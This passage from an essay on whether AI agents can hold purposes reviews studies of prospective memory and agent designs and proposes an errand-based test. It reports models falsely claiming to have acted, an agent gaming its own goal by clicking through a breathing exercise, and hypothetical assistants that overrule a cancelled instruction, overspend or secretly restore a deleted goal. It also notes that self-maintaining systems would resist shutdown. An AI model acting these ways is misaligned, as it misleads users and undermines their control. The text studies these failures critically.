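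Some processes do correct errors. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, uses programs called operators that compare the current state with a desired one. If an engineer has asked for three copies of a website and one crashes, the operator starts another. It follows steps a developer fixed in advance, so it is more like a thermostat than like Romeo. It will keep all three copies running even if nobody visits the site.

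An agent doesn't need to run all the time to keep a purpose. One that sleeps until a timer wakes it can carry out an errand, as long as it is running when it needs to act. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that chat assistants often promise to act at times when they won't be running. They gave four small models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 46 per cent of their replies either promised something they couldn't do or reported doing something they hadn't done. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 4 per cent of its replies, although it also judged every model's replies, including its own. Comparison with human judges suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol was too strict as a judge, but even after allowing for that, the small models' rate was at least 31 per cent.

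A scheduler did not completely solve the problem, because the small models still failed to call it for about 8 per cent of the promises that needed it. Those promises stay in the saved conversation, but no reminder will come.

A resumable task includes more, because its record shows what remains to be done. Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, discusses an agent that stops work with a standing instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. When the agent resumes, the approval may still be current, or someone may have replaced it. If the record contains only the instruction, the model receives the same text in both cases, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. The agent could avoid the error by checking the approval again, but it would need some reason to doubt a record that looks complete. Shen therefore wants each goal stored with its owner, the conditions under which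 it is valid and a log of changes.

Skills and permissions don't give an agent a purpose. An agent that has learned to book trains can use that skill to send someone to the wrong city, and an assistant allowed to spend £30 has no reason yet to buy anything.

### An agent that finds its own work

*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that sets itself tasks when nobody gives it any. The agent is a language model that can reason and use a browser, with an added supervising layer called System 3. This layer stores the agent's past experiences, keeps descriptions of the user and of the agent's abilities, and chooses goals. It also supplements the rewards for completed tasks with its own written assessments of how well the agent has done.

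Sophia was tested in an offline browser with a computer-generated stream of data about an imaginary user. On tasks of more than eight steps, its first-attempt success rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent over 36 hours. On familiar problems, it reused reasoning that had worked before and needed about 80 per cent fewer steps. Between hours 12 and 18, when the user was idle, it carried out 13 tasks of its own, such as reading documentation and reorganising its memory.

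The test was very limited, with one agent in one simulated setting, and the paper gives its length as 24 hours in one place and 36 in another. Sun and colleagues call it exploratory and leave comparisons with other designs for later. They did not test a version that kept the stored solutions but lacked System 3, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the improvement.

Even if the figures are accurate, working through an idle period is weak evidence of purpose, since a purpose also has to stop an agent from acting when acting would not serve it. Sophia might reorganise its memory to help with a later task, or simply because it has nothing else to do. An experimenter could test this by giving Sophia a memory that is already in good order and seeing whether Sophia leaves it alone.

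One of Sophia's own goals illustrates the difficulty, because Sophia could complete it whether or not the user felt calmer. If the user seemed stressed for more than 45 minutes, Sophia was to open a breathing exercise and keep the page in use until a program confirmed three minutes of activity. In the recorded example, Sophia opened the page, clicked the start button and waited 180 seconds. It then congratulated itself on its care for the user and reused the same steps when the signs of stress returned.

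### Keeping pending intentions apart from the past

Bei and colleagues designed PRO-MEMORY, the separate store of intentions that helped Claude Haiku 4.5 on PM-Bench, to address when an agent should act. It keeps one store of past observations and another of pending intentions. The record of each intention has five entries: a label, the objective, the condition for acting (if there is one), whether the intention is for one occasion or recurs, and a pointer to the observations that support it. The record doesn't include an action, because the best action may depend on what the agent can do when the time comes.

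Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once her manager approves them. The agent stores the objective, the condition and a pointer to her message. Whenever something relevant arrives, it rereads the linked evidence and makes one of five judgements. It waits if a colleague is still suggesting revisions, looks for the approval if it might be somewhere the agent has permission to look, and shares the slides if the approval has come. It removes the intention if it judges that someone else has already shared the slides or that the user no longer wants to share them. If the date changes, the agent adds the change to the linked evidence without overwriting the original request, so it can see both.

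Five models averaged 73 per cent on PM-Bench's simulated week with PRO-MEMORY, 69 per cent with the best rival memory system and 48 per cent with no memory system. Some of PRO-MEMORY's lead over the rival came from an optional feature that learned from the evaluator's marks after each simulated day. The rival systems did not receive those marks. In repeated runs with three models, the average lead over the strongest rival was 3.9 points with this feature and 1.9 without it.

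Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system. When they discarded all pending intentions at every new event, the scores of the two Claude models fell by only about 2 points, perhaps because the models could still read the earlier conversation. When they kept the intentions but replaced the linked evidence with whatever was most recent, Haiku's score fell by more than 8 points and its false-alarm rate more than doubled. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rereading why and when an intention applies, rather than from having it on a list.

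Two features of PRO-MEMORY make its intentions weaker than a person's. First, it removes a one-off intention as soon as it has issued the action, so if the email with the slides bounces, the agent will try again only if the error message leads it to form a new intention. Second, it gives priority to actions the model proposes in response to the current situation, and adds actions from stored intentions if there is room. A commuter whose errands worked like this would reach the bookshop only on evenings when nothing else took up her time. According to planning theory, her intention would have ruled out some of those other things in advance.

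### How much a store of intentions contributes

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, tested a simpler store, mainly with small language models (SLMs). Each record has a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary code tracks dates and statuses. The model handles only small language tasks, such as extracting an errand from a message or judging whether a later message changes it. Zhao and Wu did not train the models further, so each row below compares the same model's PM-Bench scores with different software around it.

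| Model | No store | Best memory system for past events | Intention store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% |

Gemma-E2B, which is small enough to run on a personal device, scored about as well with the store as DeepSeek-Chat did without one. So a model that is almost useless at remembering errands can do fairly well if other software remembers them. Better recall of the past did not make up for lacking the store, and it made two of the four models worse.

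The comparison doesn't isolate the store's effect, though. The same software also prompts the model to check hidden sources of news and removes errands that can't yet be due, and Zhao and Wu have not yet measured what each part contributes. DeepSeek-Chat was also slower with the store, taking 16 minutes over the simulated week instead of just over one.

Gemma was also much better at keeping errands than at revising them. Even with the store, it failed on 78 per cent of the errands that were cancelled, rescheduled or otherwise changed, compared with 22 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat. There were probably only nine such errands, since all the figures for them are multiples of a ninth.

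Like the household robot's list of actions and times, these records leave out the reason for each action. If the email system is down, the entry "when approval comes, email the slides" doesn't show that a shared folder would do just as well. PRO-MEMORY's record of the objective at least gives the agent a way to work this out.

### Commitments that do nothing and reactions that lead nowhere

Neither kind of record includes a priority, so neither helps an agent decide which pending intention matters most. João Dias Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes giving each intention a priority, a condition for ending and a list of permitted kinds of behaviour, in addition to its target and the condition for staying in force.

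Once the agent has assessed how significant the situation is, it works out how ready each intention is to become active, $\lambda_{i,t}$, and compares this with a bar, $\vartheta_t$:

$$\lambda_{i,t}>\vartheta_t$$

The threshold an intention must meet rises when an interruption would be unwelcome or an action risky, and falls in an emergency. The agent selects the intention most needed in the situation from those that meet the threshold, taking priority into account. It may still decide to wait or do nothing.

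Ferreira gives the example of an assistant that simultaneously receives a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. Normally it should raise the warning immediately, mention the alert at the next pause and summarise the messages later. But if one of the messages is that the user's child is on the way to hospital, it should raise that message first.

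The theory distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In *inert intent*, an agent has commitments, but they rarely influence what it does because it fails to connect them with what it perceives. For example, an assistant might be able to state where the cello is but say nothing when the traveller arrives without it. In *distracted relevance*, an agent reacts to whatever seems significant, without any lasting commitment guiding it. For example, an assistant might interrupt its user about every message marked "urgent".

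Ferreira claims that the design itself rules out both failures, because the agent's intentions feed into its assessment of significance, which in turn feeds into the activation of each intention. This is too optimistic, because a calculation can receive an input and give it almost no weight, just as the adults who neglected the plus sign had the rule available. Ferreira also acknowledges that a message written to seem urgent could lower the threshold and make the agent act when it shouldn't. The theory is a useful description of what a designer has to connect, but Ferreira reports no experiments, so we don't yet know how well an agent built this way would behave.

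### Whose purpose is it?

Suppose the commuter asks an always-on assistant to get the novel for her because her book club is discussing it on Saturday. If the assistant searches for it all week, we could say that the assistant has a purpose, or that only the commuter does.

One view is that an assigned goal counts as the assistant's purpose if it governs what the assistant does. The best argument for this is that people's purposes are often assigned too. A courier who goes around a closed road and turns back when the sender cancels is pursuing the delivery, even though someone else assigned it. Ferreira likewise separates the origin of a goal from authority over it. An agent can be autonomous with goals its builder gave it, as long as nobody retains the authority to revoke them. If someone does, the agent acts under a *mandate*, a revocable record of what it may do on that person's behalf.

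A critic could reply that the courier took the job for her own reasons, such as wages, and could have refused it, whereas the assistant would look for a cookery book just as diligently if someone changed one line of its instructions. Finding the novel would then be the commuter's purpose, and the assistant would be the commuter's instrument, like a pen. But a pen can't find another way to write when its ink runs out. Because the assistant's goal is so easy to replace, we have reason to doubt that it cares about the novel, but its search can still depend on that goal at every step.

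A more demanding view is that the system must have values of its own. The argument for this is strongest when something unforeseen happens. If the book club breaks up on Wednesday, an assistant with only the instruction "get the novel" has no basis for recognizing that the errand may be pointless. An agent with values could consider whether the errand still served them. It might also be harder to divert from its purpose, because its values would give it grounds to resist the latest message.

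On Wednesday, however, the assistant needs a good understanding of what the *commuter* values. If it had strong literary opinions of its own, it might go ahead and buy the novel because it thought reading it would be good for her. It is also hard to say when a system's values are its own. Sophia chose many of its tasks, but its designers supplied its long-term goal of becoming a trustworthy "desk companion" and five principles that it could not change. People didn't choose their biological rewards either, so choosing all of one's values can't be a requirement for having values of one's own.

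The most restrictive view is that only self-maintaining organisms have purposes. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, traces this view to the philosopher Hans Jonas and to Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, who criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues' feedback account for leaving out norms internal to the system. An organism must keep itself going or cease to exist, so success and failure make a difference to the organism itself. This offers an answer to the question of what makes one resting place a goal and another just a place where something stopped. An organism doesn't need a brain to have purposes in this sense. A fungus can regrow towards food it found earlier, even after being moved, which helps keep it alive. The assistant, by contrast, will be in the same condition on Saturday whether or not it finds the novel.

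Šekrst replies that internal norms need not be biological. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described systems that keep certain *essential variables*, such as temperature, within limits and reorganise themselves when their usual corrections fail. His account applies to machines as well as animals. A defender of the organism view could answer that a machine's limits come from its designer, whereas an organism produces and maintains the body that has the limits.

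Another difficulty for that view is that people have many purposes that do nothing to maintain them. Someone may ruin her health to finish a novel, and finishing it is still her purpose. Self-maintenance may explain how creatures came to care about anything, but it doesn't determine what their purposes are. Self-maintenance would also be an odd thing to require of an assistant, because a system that worked to keep itself going would have its own reason to resist being switched off.

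If having a purpose means selecting, correcting and stopping behaviour according to an end, the assistant can have one without valuing the novel or having anything at stake. An experimenter can find out whether it has one.

### A test for the commuter's assistant

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes judging AI systems by whether they remain the same conversational partner over time. A system would have to remember important facts, persist in its goals, correct its own errors, keep a stable style and set of opinions, and stay in its role. For example, if a user mentions a food allergy in one session, the assistant should allow for it when planning meals four sessions later. Persisting in a goal means keeping it across changes of subject until the agent completes or explicitly revises it, and recording any revision. It also means putting accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing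 the user.

These criteria include no procedure or pass marks, and many concern identity. The commuter's assistant could change its tone on Tuesday, or even run on a different model, and still get her the novel, or it could sound the same all week and forget the book. Intervening on the errand would test its purpose more directly.

Suppose she asks for the novel on Monday, gives her reason and sets a £30 limit. The assistant can read her email, buy from online shops and reserve library books, and it has other work to do for her. On Wednesday, before it has found a copy, an experimenter makes one of six changes.

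| Change | What a purposive assistant does | A telling failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Interruption*: the software restarts and an urgent travel problem arrives | Deals with the travel problem, then resumes the search without a reminder | It waits for her to mention the novel again |
| *Blocked route*: its usual bookshop closes | Tries other shops and the library, within £30 | It checks the closed shop all week, or overspends |
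| *Worthless outcome*: an email announces that the club has switched to another book | Buys nothing and asks whether she still wants the novel | It buys the novel on Thursday |
| *Completed goal*: a friend emails to say that she has given the commuter a copy | Ends the search and cancels any library reservation | It continues until it has bought a copy itself |
| *Withdrawn instruction*: she writes that she no longer wants it to get the novel | Stops at once | It continues because she would enjoy the book |
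| *Deleted record*: the errand disappears from its store of intentions | Asks her about it if it finds other traces, and otherwise does nothing | It secretly restores the errand from a backup |

An assistant that gave up whenever anything happened would do well in the weeks when the outcome is worthless, the goal is complete or the instruction has been withdrawn. The experimenter therefore needs matching weeks in which similar news arrives but the assistant should keep looking. A different club could change its book, the friend could give her a different novel, or a bookshop's web page could contain the words "the customer has cancelled". The web page should not stop the search because, as Ferreira holds, an instruction must come from someone with authority over the agent, and the agent must verify this without relying on what the text claims.

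Cancelling an errand and making its outcome worthless test an assistant in different ways. When the club changes its book, the assistant has to work out that the commuter may no longer have a reason to want the novel. When she cancels, it has to stop even if her reason is as good as ever, because the errand was hers to cancel. An assistant that stopped only when it judged the outcome worthless would overrule her whenever it disagreed with her, while one that stopped only on command would obey her without understanding what the errand was for.

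Besides ending the search, the assistant has to call off any other agents it has given part of the work. If it has ordered a copy, it should cancel the order where it has permission to, and tell her if it can't. It shouldn't spend the £30 on something else she might like. If it had just found a copy for £5, it could reasonably mention that, but if she doesn't answer, the errand stays cancelled. A relativised goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense would be too weak, because it would only *allow* the assistant to stop.

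Deleting the entry shows where the assistant was keeping its purpose. If the experimenter removes it and the search continues unchanged, something else was guiding the search, perhaps the saved conversation. If the search ends, the entry was at least partly guiding it. Once every trace of the purpose is gone, stopping doesn't count against the assistant. But the commuter might have deleted the entry herself to cancel the search, so the assistant should ask before resuming. An agent that hid copies of its goals from her would be treating her as an obstacle to get around.

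The recent designs would probably do well on different parts of this test. In a case Bei and colleagues describe, PRO-MEMORY dropped a planned call to an insurance desk after a cancellation and stayed silent at the original time, while a rival system later proposed the call again. PRO-MEMORY might do worse if a shop accepted the order and then found that it had no copy, because the intention would already have been removed. Zhao and Wu's store could mark the errand as cancelled, but its record has no place for the book club, so the model would have to connect the club's change of plan with the novel.

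Withdrawing the errand is also different from switching the assistant off. Ferreira points out that the power to end an agent's authority to act for someone is separate from the power to end its operation, and that different people may hold them. After the commuter cancels the errand, the assistant can stop looking for the novel but continue managing her calendar, with its saved conversations and knowledge of bookshops intact.
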